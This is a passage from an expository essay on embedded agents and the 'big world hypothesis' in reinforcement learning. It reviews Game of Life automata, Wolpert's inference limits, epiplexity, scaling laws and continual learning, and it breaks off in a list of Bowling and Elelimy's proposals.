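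The *boundary* of a region is the set of outside cells that, together with the region itself, determine what the region will be next. For a single cell in the Game of Life, these are its eight neighbours. For a block of 10 by 10 cells, they form a ring of 44. Looking further ahead requires a larger boundary, because the ring's present state does not determine the ring's next state. A cell's state after $k$ steps depends on a block of $(2k+1)^2$ cells:

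| Steps ahead | Block that determines one cell | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 by 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 by 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 21 by 21 | 441 |
| 100 | 201 by 201 | 40,401 |

The agent is an *embedded automaton*, which consists of three sets of positions and two rules. The positions in $X$ hold its input, those in $Y$ its output, and those in $\Theta$ its internal state. If $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ are the symbols they currently hold, the rules are

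$$y = \pi(x; \theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x; \theta),$$

where $\theta'$ is the next internal state. In the terms of reinforcement learning, $x$ is an observation, $y$ is an action, $\theta$ is the agent state, and $u$ is the learning rule. The agent has no separate machinery to carry out these rules, since the environment's own dynamics do so.

### The condition on the boundary

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, acting in a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. The proof needs a condition: for some number of steps $k$,

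$$b^k(\Theta) = X,$$

where $b^k(\Theta)$ is the boundary of the agent's internal state over $k$ steps. Everything outside that could affect the agent's internal state during those steps has to be part of its input. Emmy can then be treated much like Alexei, with a small memory and a partial view of a very large game.

The condition is hard to meet if the agent is slow. Suppose an agent's internal state fills a 10-by-10 block of cells, and the agent takes 1,000 steps of the Game of Life to process one input. Anything within 1,000 cells of the block could affect it in that time, so the input would have to consist of about four million cells, all read at the start. A protective wall of cells would not help, because the equivalence has to hold for every possible state of the grid, including those without a wall.

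With $k = 1$ the condition is easy to meet, since the input is only the ring of 44 cells. But an empty patch of grid then meets it as well as a thinking machine does. If a stray pattern crashes into the machine and wrecks it, the formalism treats the collision as one more input and the wreckage as the updated internal state. The region is also a fixed set of cells, so a *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, soon leaves any region drawn around it. The construction captures Emmy's lack of room much better than it captures her ability to move, break or rebuild herself.

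### What a finite agent cannot do

An embedded automaton has a finite internal state, which limits its capacity. A region of 100 cells in the Game of Life has $2^{100}$ possible configurations, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, so an automaton occupying that region can never distinguish more than that many situations. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the agent cannot produce certain sequences of inputs and outputs.

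Part of the argument uses a standard result about finite automata. An automaton with two states can determine whether a string of any length contains an even number of 1s. But no finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in strings of every length, because the number of open brackets can outgrow its memory. A universal environment can run a program that checks this, so it can do something that the agent cannot.

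They also argue that an automaton must eventually return to an earlier state, so it can't produce a pattern that takes longer to repeat than its number of states allows. This is true if its input stays the same. If the input varies, an automaton that copies it can output the digits of π for as long as the environment supplies them. Even with a constant input, the limit may never matter, because a 100-cell agent that changed state a billion times a second could run for about 40 trillion years before repeating itself.

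Any finite agent in an infinite world has limited capacity, whether or not the world runs it. If the agent is embedded, it also can never outgrow its world, and it faces two further limits that Lewandowski and colleagues mention only briefly. An agent that can compute anything computable has a minimum size, so it can't read and write arbitrarily small parts of the world. It may also need several steps of the world for each step of its own, in which case it misses some of what happens in between. These limits follow more directly from the agent's place in the world than limited capacity does, because they would apply even in a finite world.

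### Can a part of the world model the whole?

Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy cannot hold a complete model of her world because the model would have to include her, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head."

In a finite world, a part always has fewer pieces than the whole, so it can't represent the whole perfectly. An agent with 10 bits of memory can distinguish at most 1,024 states of the world, so if there are more, it must confuse some of them. A reader of the essay objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, but another replied that this works only for infinite sets. For example, the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, but one can pair the two sets off exactly, 2 with 1, 4 with 2, and so on.

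Self-describing programs are a better objection, because they are finite. A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code. The following instruction does the same in English: Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Applying the part before the quotation to the quoted words produces the whole instruction. The same words serve once as an instruction and once as the text to print, so no infinite series of copies within copies is needed. An agent can therefore contain a complete description of its own program.

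Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, takes this much further. He considers a universe that follows a computable rule and contains a computer that can run any program. Let $g(\Delta t, w, n)$ be the state of the entire universe at time $\Delta t$, if the computer starts with program $n$ and everything else starts in state $w$. Wolpert proves that for every $\Delta t$ there is a program $n$ whose output, given $w$, is

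$$T_n(w) = g(\Delta t, w, n).$$

The computer works out the state of the whole universe, including its own state at that moment. The proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which generalizes the trick behind quines. Roughly, one can always write a program that can use its own complete text in its calculations.

But the answer always arrives after the moment it describes. If the computer finished by time $\Delta t$, its memory would contain a full record of the universe at $\Delta t$, including that same memory and everything else, so the record would have to be longer than itself. Wolpert also points out that a program can satisfy his definition disappointingly, by counting the steps until $\Delta t$ and only then working out what the universe was like at that time.

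His computer is also very unlike Emmy. Its memory can grow without limit and the rest of its universe is finite, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues put a finite agent in an unlimited world. Wolpert's computer also needs the exact starting state of everything outside it. His result shows that self-reference alone does not prevent a part from modelling the whole, but it doesn't apply to an agent that lacks the memory or the information.

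Even an agent that stored a perfect description of its world could predict an event only by computing it before it happened. Sometimes this is easy. In the Game of Life, three live cells in a row form a *blinker*, which alternates between horizontal and vertical. After a million undisturbed steps, it will look the same as it does now, because a million is even. Other processes have no such shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines these *computationally irreducible* processes and proves that no computation of their $n$th state can be faster than simulating them step by step. An agent that is slower than its world therefore can't compute the state of such a process before it occurs, however good its description is. How much this limits the agent depends on how much of what it cares about is irreducible.

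### Questions that a device cannot answer

An agent inside the world also cannot reliably answer some questions, however large or fast it is. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves this for anything that observes, predicts or remembers. It defines an *inference device* by two functions of the entire history of the universe, $u$. The *setup* $X(u)$ is the device's configuration, including the question it is to answer. The *conclusion* $Y(u)$ is its answer, yes or no. Both depend on $u$ because the device is part of the universe.

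The device *infers* a fact about the universe, such as tomorrow's temperature, if for every possible value there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is this the value?" The answer must be correct in every history of the universe in which the device has that setup.

For every device, there is a yes-or-no fact that it cannot infer. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) traces such results to the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

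A device can be unable to answer a question correctly even if the question doesn't mention the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and a computer will display yes or no at noon. Let $H$ be the set of states at one o'clock that follow, by the laws of physics, from the possible noon states in which the display shows yes. Suppose the question put to the computer is whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside $H$. If it displays yes, the universe will be inside $H$, and if it displays no, the universe will be outside. The computer is wrong either way, even if its programmer has given it the correct answer.

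Wolpert concludes that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to think that perfect knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction of the future. The conclusion doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds however much computing power is available.

A second device may be able to answer a question that the first cannot, but two devices cannot always do this for each other. Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other, and proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. If they could, we could set up the first so that its answer always matched the second's, and the second so that its answer was always the opposite of the first's. With both setups in place, the answers would have to be both the same and different. Players of Matching Pennies who try to predict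 each other face a similar difficulty.

Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can force another into any setup and work out what it would conclude there. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

These theorems are about embedded agents in the fullest sense, since they depend on the device being part of what it describes. However, they do not show that the world is too large for the agent, because a device that filled almost the whole universe would face the same limits as a pocket calculator. Wolpert remarks that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions, and for any single fact there is some possible device that can infer it.

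### Where the agent ends

The capacity result depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, and people routinely keep part of their memory outside their heads. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent can use its surroundings as memory. It calls an observation an *artifact* if it guarantees that the agent made some other particular observation earlier. For example, when a reader sees a page corner that she folded down to mark her place, she knows that she once saw the page unfolded.

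If a history contains an artifact, one can provably remove at least one observation from the history without losing any information about what the agent will observe next. For example, an agent that sees a folded page doesn't have to remember the unfolded page, because the fold already records it.

In experiments, simulated agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each agent saw only a patch of noisy pixels around its current location, and its capacity was the number of adjustable weights it used to estimate the value of each action. When the shortest path to the goal was not visible, the simplest kind of agent needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. When the path was visible, agents reached the goal reliably with far fewer weights, and an agent with 16 weights earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights and no visible path.

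This comparison overstates how much the world served as memory. The researchers drew the path, so it showed the agent where to go as well as where it had been. Agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller patch of pixels, so the experiment limited their view along with their memory. In a fairer test, the agents left their own trail, which gradually faded. The trail also helped, but the evidence that it replaced internal capacity was statistically significant at only one size, 256 weights. Together with the theorem, these results are reasonable evidence that an agent's surroundings can replace some of its memory, but they don't establish how much.

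The Turing machine is a more decisive example. Its head is a finite automaton, and a few dozen internal states are more than enough for a universal machine. If we count the head as the agent and the tape as its environment, the capacity result applies to the head. Yet the head and tape together can carry out any computation, including checking brackets in strings of any length. The limits on finite automata therefore restrict what an agent can do without writing anything down, but an agent in a universal environment with plenty of empty space can overcome them by storing information in that environment.

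In the Game of Life, no influence travels faster than one cell per step, so an agent that stores a record 100 cells outside itself needs at least 200 steps to request and retrieve it. Something else may erase the record in the meantime. One could instead count the external storage as part of the agent, which would give the agent a larger capacity. The agent would still be smaller than its world, because any finite border leaves an infinite world outside it. But the capacity of the space inside the border may be a poor guide to what the agent can do.

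Finite capacity also doesn't show that any particular task is too hard, as the service-station agent with its single bit of memory illustrates. One bit is also enough to track an undisturbed blinker forever, even though the rules that govern it could run every program ever written. Lewandowski and colleagues use their own objective, *interactivity*, on which an agent can always do better with more capacity.

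## Is the world too large in the sense that matters?

A thermostat is tiny compared with the building whose heating it controls, but it may do its job as well as any larger device could. Researchers disagree about how many real tasks a small agent can do as well as a larger one.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. In their full statement, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), they say the agent can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the value or best action for every state.

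Demski and Garrabrant claim only that Emmy has no room for a detailed model of her world, so she might still have room for the best policy. Javed and Sutton claim that, for many problems, the agent has no room for the best policy. The summary of an earlier talk by Javed, in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), also states that the agent cannot represent the best policy.

Few people would dispute that today's robots are too small to model everything around them. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve, and Jeen reports two reasons. First, more computing power allows better sensors, which reveal more of the world. Smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. Second, the world will contain more complex agents. One can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by treating the beginner's moves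 as nearly random, but simulating a game against AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing itself, requires modeling its whole policy.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the world is obviously far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. For example, his interviewers' thoughts matter to him because he has come to talk about investment, but he sees no way to simulate them.

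The argument from sensors is the weaker of the two, because an agent can ignore data it doesn't need. The essay *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* gives the example of a video of moving cubes. Scratches and lighting may account for most of the information in the video, while a few numbers describe how the cubes move. A robot that stacks cubes would see more scratches with a sharper camera, but it wouldn't need a larger policy. Better sensors require a larger policy only if they reveal something that changes the best action, such as a hairline crack in a cube that has to bear weight.

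Other agents are harder to ignore, because their choices often affect the reward. They also benefit from cheaper computing, so an agent that doubles its memory gains no advantage over rivals that do the same. The Go example is about predicting an opponent, but an agent can play well without doing that. A player of Matching Pennies who flips a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent. In Go, some policy guarantees the best result that any policy can guarantee, and it doesn't depend on the opponent. But no known agent is large enough to store that policy, and stronger opponents punish mistakes that weaker ones miss. A crude policy that beats every beginner may lose every game to AlphaZero. In competitive tasks, an agent therefore needs a larger policy to win as its opponents get stronger.

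### The case for small solutions

Someone can reject the big world hypothesis and still accept that the world is enormous. The best argument against the hypothesis is that good solutions are often simple, and a large learner has capacity to spare for finding them. For example, a child who has learned to add remembers one short procedure instead of an endless table of sums.

Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, for three reasons. The more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer functions can solve them all. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation,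 if there is one. Training also favours simple functions that fit the data.

If this is right, a learner might one day be large enough to hold everything it needs. But networks can agree and still leave out a great deal, just as two road maps can show all the same motorways and both omit the street a driver needs. Jeen leaves the reader to choose between the hypotheses, but expects the world to stay big in the short run and probably to get smaller in the long run.

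Jeen's own experiments, which compare ways of controlling heating and cooling in three simulated buildings over a year, provide more direct evidence. One controller follows a simple rule, like an ordinary thermostat. Another is a learning agent that first practised for ten simulated years in the same building. Both kept the average temperature within the target range on at least 97 percent of days.

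| Building | Sensor readings and other state variables | Emissions with simple rule (tonnes of CO₂) | Emissions with practised agent (tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 59 | 19.74 | 19.75 |
| Office block, Greece | 56 | 9.61 | 8.08 |
| Mixed-use building, Greece | 37 | 68.09 | 45.49 |

The seminar centre has the most variables, yet the simple rule did as well there as the practised agent. Jeen attributes this to the climate, which is so cold that the best policy is to heat for most of the year. In the mixed-use building, which has the fewest variables, the simple rule produced about 50 percent more emissions than the practised agent. The controller there had more ways to save energy because it could adjust airflow as well as temperature settings. Three simulated buildings are a small sample, and the practised agent may not be optimal, but in this case the environment's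 size was a poor guide to how much a more complex policy could gain.

### World size and policy size

A toy example shows how far the two kinds of size can differ. Suppose a world's state consists of 1,000 bits, which gives $2^{1000}$ possible states, or about $10^{301}$. The agent sees only the first bit and earns a reward whenever its action matches that bit. The other 999 bits may follow laws of any complexity. Copying the first bit is optimal, and the agent needs to hold only that bit to do it. A table of the best action in every state would have about $10^{301}$ entries, but the agent doesn't need the table because one short rule generates it.

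Now suppose that the agent sees 20 bits, which can form about a million combinations, and that a coin flip determined the correct action for each combination in advance. This world has far fewer states, but almost certainly no short rule generates the right actions, so a perfect policy takes about a million bits to store. An agent with half that much memory could memorize half the answers and guess the rest, which would make it right 75 percent of the time. By a standard result in information theory, even the best use of that memory could raise this only to about 89 percent.

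An agent's small size therefore costs it reward when it often meets situations that call for different actions, and no rule that fits within its limits can generate those actions. To state this more exactly, let $V(C)$ be the highest average reward that any policy can earn with capacity $C$. The world is too large for an agent of capacity $C$, in the sense that matters, if $V(C)$ is well below what a larger agent could earn. In the first example, $V$ stops rising at one bit. In the second, it keeps rising until about a million. (Leung's ratio of possible worlds to memory states makes a similar comparison.)

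An agent may need far more memory to find a policy than to store it. Suppose the correct action depends on whether some unknown subset of 1,000 visible bits contains an odd number of 1s. Storing the policy takes only 1,000 bits, one for each visible bit to record whether it belongs to the subset. An agent that can store a little over 1,000 examples, or about a million bits, can identify the subset by solving a system of equations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Raz that if a learner's memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of visible bits, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially.

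This supports the idea that spare capacity helps a learner find simple solutions. A small agent may therefore never discover a policy that would easily fit in its memory.

### What a learner with limited computing can extract

To take limits on computing time into account, Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure a learner can extract from data within a given time. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program

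$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can assign a probability to the data within the time limit, and $|P|$ is a program's length in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms, and the *time-bounded entropy* $H_T(X)$ is the value of the second term for that program.

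Suppose a dataset contains a million bits. A 100-bit program that treats them all as coin flips gives a total of 1,000,100 bits. A 5,000-bit program that recognizes some patterns encodes the data in 900,000 bits, for a total of 905,000. If the second program is the best available, the data's epiplexity is 5,000 bits. If that program takes too long to run and no faster one finds the patterns, the learner must use the first program, and the epiplexity is 100 bits.

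The output of a secure pseudorandom number generator has low algorithmic complexity, because a short program produces it from a short secret key. But to any learner that runs in polynomial time and lacks the key, it looks almost completely random and has almost no epiplexity.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the curve of the network's prediction error during training and its final error. The area is small if the network learns everything right away or learns nothing, and large if the error keeps falling for a long time.

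#### Three deterministic worlds

One of their experiments uses *elementary cellular automata*, simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each world is a single row of 64 cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given the starting row, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later.

- Under rule 15, they soon predicted the row as well as possible. The data contained little structure and little apparent randomness.
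- Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data looked entirely random.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and extracted a large amount of structure.

All three rules fit in eight bits. We can therefore infer little from the length of a world's laws about how much a limited learner can gain from studying that world.

Another experiment with rule 54 compared two kinds of network. One predicted the final row directly, while the other could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, direct prediction was better. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks learned to recognize recurring patterns, such as gliders, and what happens when they collide. With more computing power, they learned more of these regularities and the measured epiplexity rose. Past a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably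 because they had learned the short rule and had enough computing power to apply it 48 times.

In this world, the smaller learner needed the longer program. That favours the opponents of the big world hypothesis, because a world may stop looking complicated once the agent has enough computing power to use a simple description. But Finzi and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, and they expect more computing to usually reveal more structure in natural data. A short program might in principle reproduce that data by simulating basic physics, but no physically possible observer could run it.

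In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram suggests that concepts correspond to pockets of the world where prediction has a shortcut, and that an abstract concept such as "big cats" covers many of these pockets at once. An agent that uses abstractions can store one fact in place of many, so a large world need not overwhelm it. However, Wolfram adds that the network of pockets can itself be irreducible, so abstraction may not always be enough.

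Epiplexity also counts structure that has nothing to do with reward. In the 1,000-bit world, the 999 irrelevant bits could have high epiplexity, but the agent would gain no reward by learning their structure. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that more structure doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task. They trained networks on records of chess games and found more epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than when it came after. Networks trained with the final position first were later better at judging who was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

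### Does more capacity keep paying?

Finzi and colleagues also measured natural data and found that structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information. Text had the most structure. In a collection of small images, more than 99 percent of the information looked random to the networks, mostly because they could not predict exact pixels. This is another reason to doubt that sharper sensors make a task harder, although larger networks might find more structure.

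To estimate what happens at larger scales, they use *scaling laws*, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to the performance of many networks. A network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens (small pieces of data, such as parts of words) has a prediction error of about

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha} + \left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $E$, $N_0$, $D_0$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the kind of data. According to this formula, a larger network always does better, but by less and less. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters only halve the second term, and no increase can bring the error below $E$.

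From the same formula, Finzi and colleagues derive how much structure a learner could extract from a fixed dataset with unlimited computing. For a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens, the estimate is

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{\,1-\beta}.$$

Any fixed dataset contains a finite amount of structure, so a large enough learner can extract nearly all of it. But the amount grows without limit as the dataset grows. If $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. An embedded agent keeps having new experiences, so its situation is more like the growing dataset, which favours Javed and Sutton's view.

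That support is limited because the result extrapolates a fitted formula far beyond the networks researchers have trained. The result also concerns prediction error, and a small improvement in prediction can matter a great deal in one task and not at all in another.

### Large models with fixed parameters

Developers usually train a large language model once and then keep its parameters fixed while people use it. If the model handles situations that arise later well, that is some evidence that it has enough capacity. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton finds it strange to expect expertise from a system whose "weights never change". One of his interviewers objects that these models store memories about their users and learn from what they read during a conversation.

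The interviewer has a point, because an agent's state includes its memory as well as its parameters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also counts changes in memory or other internal state as learning, provided that new evidence can keep influencing behaviour. It describes two sets of tests in which agents can adapt this way. In ARC-AGI-3, agents have to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them, and some do so by keeping a record of what has happened. In Melting Pot, agents meet unfamiliar partners and opponents. Their parameters stay fixed during the test, but their internal state changes with what they observe.

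Fixed parameters therefore do not prevent an agent from adapting. But neither test is much like a lifetime in a large world. ARC-AGI-3 consists of separate levels that the agent can restart, and in Melting Pot only the other players change, not the rules of the game. An agent that adapts within one game might still run out of capacity if it had to retain what it learned from thousands of them.

Meinert and colleagues warn that, without tight resource limits, "a sufficiently large fixed model can hide the capacity problem". A model with room for every problem in a test never has to choose what to keep. One could reply that if the model has room for everything the task requires, there is no problem to hide. This is a good reply for tasks that involve a limited range of problems. For an open-ended task, success on a short test says little about whether the model would eventually run out of room.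 (Even if it did, showing that it must therefore keep learning forever would take a further argument.)

### How to settle the question for a given task

Javed and Sutton's claim is about "many" problems, so single examples such as a thermostat or Go can neither refute nor establish it. For a particular kind of task, researchers could estimate $V(C)$ by training agents of many sizes, giving each ample experience, and measuring the average reward. The big world hypothesis holds for that task if the reward is still rising at the largest feasible size, but not if it stops rising at a smaller one.

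A flat curve could also mean that the larger agents failed to use their extra capacity. Researchers can check this if they know the highest reward any policy could earn, as in the 1,000-bit world, or if they can try several very different training methods. If the curve rises, the larger agents may have needed their extra capacity only to find a good policy. To test this, researchers could train a small agent to imitate a large one. If the small agent earns as much reward, it has enough capacity to perform the task, and the extra capacity was needed only for learning.

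Varying the number of problems the agent has to handle would also help, as Meinert and colleagues suggest. If 100 times as many problems require only twice the capacity, the problems share a lot of structure, and a moderately large agent may cope with all of them. If they require 100 times the capacity, each problem needs its own answer, as in the world of coin flips, and any fixed capacity eventually runs out.

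In competitive tasks, the other agents' capacity also has to increase during the experiment. A trading program might gain nothing from extra capacity against its current rivals, but need much more once they improve.

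## Must a limited agent keep learning?

Suppose a task is too large for an agent, meaning that the agent would earn more reward if it had more capacity. The agent could look for the best policy that fits in its memory and then keep that policy forever, or it could keep changing what it holds in memory for as long as it runs. If the world keeps changing, continuing to learn is easy to justify. The dispute is mostly about worlds whose laws never change, where it seems that an agent should eventually be able to finish learning.

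### Tracking in an unchanging world

Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that an agent can do better if it never stops learning, even if its environment stays the same. They contrasted *converging*, or settling on the single best solution for all conditions, with *tracking*, or continually adjusting an approximate solution to current conditions.

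Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes an experiment of this kind in detail. An agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. On some steps it looks at the colour around it, and it has to predict the probability $y$ of seeing black. Its only memory is one number, $w$:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}, \qquad w' = w + \alpha\,(s - y),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the agent saw black and 0 if it saw white, $w'$ is the updated number, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the step size shrinks towards zero, the agent converges to a prediction of 50 percent, which is the best constant prediction. With a step size of 4, an agent that starts at 50 percent and sees black twice raises its prediction to 92 percent. If it then sees white, the prediction drops to 23 percent.

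Koop scored the predictions with the same logarithmic penalty as in the fair-coin example, but used natural logarithms. The converged agent had an average penalty of 0.69. With well-chosen step sizes, tracking reduced this to 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 percent of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half of them, and 0.45 when it looked on 20 percent. Tracking helped even though the regions never moved, because the colour the agent had just seen was a good guide to the next one.

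The comparison favours endless learning less than it seems to, because the converged agent could not use what it had just seen. An agent with one bit of memory could follow the fixed rule "expect the last colour you saw" and would also do much better than a constant prediction. The experiment shows that an agent should use recent observations, but whether that counts as learning depends on how one defines learning.

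A second experiment used Go on a 5×5 board. Both agents judged positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging agent learned its weights from 250,000 practice games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking agent started each game with no knowledge and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. In one position in Koop's thesis, the converging agent plays in the centre, which is usually a strong move. The tracking agent finds that only a corner move wins here.

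| Largest pattern | Number of patterns | Games won by tracking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 75 | 62.5% |
| 2 by 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% |
| 3 by 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% |

The tracking agent also used less than half as much computing time in total. But its advantage grew as the agents could recognize more patterns, whereas one might expect it to shrink if tracking makes up for a lack of memory. Koop found this slightly surprising, and suggested that with the smallest patterns even the tracking agent could not tell good moves from bad ones. The tracking agent also knew the rules and used them to look ahead from the current position, while the converging agent did not look ahead. Part of the advantage may therefore come from looking ahead, which an agent with fixed weights could also do.

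Sutton and colleagues also tested an agent that adjusts its own step size. The adjustment had a large long-term effect on the black-and-white problem but a small effect on a similar problem where the agent could converge. Learning how to adapt well is more useful to an agent that has to keep adapting.

### When relearning pays

In most learning theory, the agent tries to discover a fixed fact, such as which of two coins is more likely to land heads. Its regret per step is how much worse it does than an agent that knew the fact from the start. As it gathers evidence, this regret shrinks towards zero, and the agent has then finished learning. Kumar and colleagues argue that when computation is limited, regret typically persists because the agent can never hold everything that would be useful. They add that an agent with such limits can benefit from adapting forever, even in an unchanging world.

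Kumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts electricity prices. Prices follow one rule in summer and another in winter, and neither rule ever changes. A large agent can learn both rules and then stop learning. A small agent with room for only one rule may do better to relearn each season's rule when that season arrives. They compare this to people who forget how to fill in their tax forms and have to work it out again every year.

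Whether switching rules each season is worthwhile depends on how long the seasons last. Suppose the small agent is always right when it uses the current season's rule and always wrong when it uses the other. At the start of each season it needs 10 steps to replace one rule with the other, and it is wrong on all of them. If each season lasts $L$ steps, and $L$ is at least 10, its average error is $10/L$. An agent that keeps the summer rule forever is wrong half the time.

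| Length of season (steps) | Average error if the agent relearns | Average error with one fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Relearning is better than keeping one rule only when a season lasts more than 20 steps. In shorter seasons, the same small agent in the same unchanging world should pick a rule and stop learning. The threshold is higher if a compromise rule works fairly well all year. If a single rule were wrong only 20 percent of the time in both seasons, relearning would be better only in seasons of more than 50 steps.

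The example also shows that an agent can have persistent regret whether or not it keeps learning. Compared with an agent that knows both rules, the relearning agent makes 10 extra errors per season forever, and the agent with one fixed rule makes $L/2$ extra errors per season on average. The regret persists because the agent is limited, and its persistence doesn't show whether the agent should relearn or keep one fixed rule.

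Finding a rule can take far more memory than storing it, as in the problem of the 1,000 visible bits. An agent too small to store two rules may therefore also be too small to relearn either one. In that case, its designer should give it the better rule and turn off learning.

### What it means never to stop

To say that an agent "never stops learning", we need to distinguish learning from ordinary behaviour. An agent that turns left at one junction and right at the next may not have learned anything in between. To make this distinction, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, first choose a set of complete policies, which they call a *basis*. For a neural network, the basis might contain one policy for each possible setting of the weights.

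A *learning rule* then picks a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent settles, or *reaches* the basis, if at some point it starts to behave exactly like one member and does so forever after. If $\lambda$ is the agent and $\Lambda_B$ is the basis, this means that

$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for some } h,\ \text{some } \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \text{ and every } h',$$

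where $h$ is a history that could occur and $h'$ is any possible continuation of it. An agent is a *continual learning agent* if one can describe it as switching among members of the basis and it never settles on one. A problem counts as *continual reinforcement learning* if all the best available agents are of this kind.

In one example from Abel and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid of squares with walls and rewards. At each step, the environment has a 0.001 probability of switching to another of ten layouts, without any signal to the agent. The basis contains policies that take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. No such policy is best for every layout, so the best agents keep switching between policies. Abel and colleagues compared an agent with a constant step size to one whose step size shrank to zero. The agent with the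 constant step size kept learning and earned more reward, a result they call unsurprising.

Under this definition, the same agent can be a continual learner relative to one basis and not relative to another. If the basis for the electricity problem contains only the summer rule and the winter rule, the relearning agent is a continual learner, because it switches between them forever. If the basis also contains the complete procedure "use your current rule until it fails, then spend 10 steps replacing it", the agent is not a continual learner, because it has followed that one procedure since the first step.

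Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this. Outside a special case, any continual learning problem stops being one under some other basis that can produce all the same agents. In response, they say they suspect that any definition of learning or convergence has to refer to something arbitrary. They add that in practice the designer doesn't really get to choose the basis, because they have a particular network of a particular size and a set method for updating its weights.

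The second reply is convincing for an engineer because it gives a clear meaning to the claim that no fixed setting of this network's weights is best. But the claim is then about a particular design, and the original question was about limited agents in general.

The problem is hard to avoid for an agent with finite memory, because the rule that updates its agent state never changes. If part of the rule seems to change, that part belongs to the agent state, and another fixed rule updates it. Any learner with finite memory is therefore also a fixed automaton. For example, the five-state automata of Halpern and colleagues occasionally retry a risky action in case the world has improved, so they keep adapting forever without any change to their design. A language model with fixed weights can likewise adapt by adding notes to a file, until the file is full.

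Designers can still disagree about how to divide an agent's limited memory between long-lasting knowledge and recent events, and about whether the long-lasting part should ever become fixed. These choices affect how much reward the agent earns, whichever part one calls learning.

### Judging an agent that never finishes

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, think that researchers have been using the wrong tools for such agents. They reject four habits of ordinary reinforcement learning and propose a replacement for each:

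- **The model of the world.** Researchers usually assume a Markov decision process, often one in which the agent can get back to any earlier state. Bowling and Elelimy assume only that each observation may depend in any way on the whole history.
- **The product.** Researchers usually train an agent to produce a finished policy and then test the policy. Bowling and Elelimy care about how the agent behaves in response to experience, so that all of its past is training and all of its future is a test.
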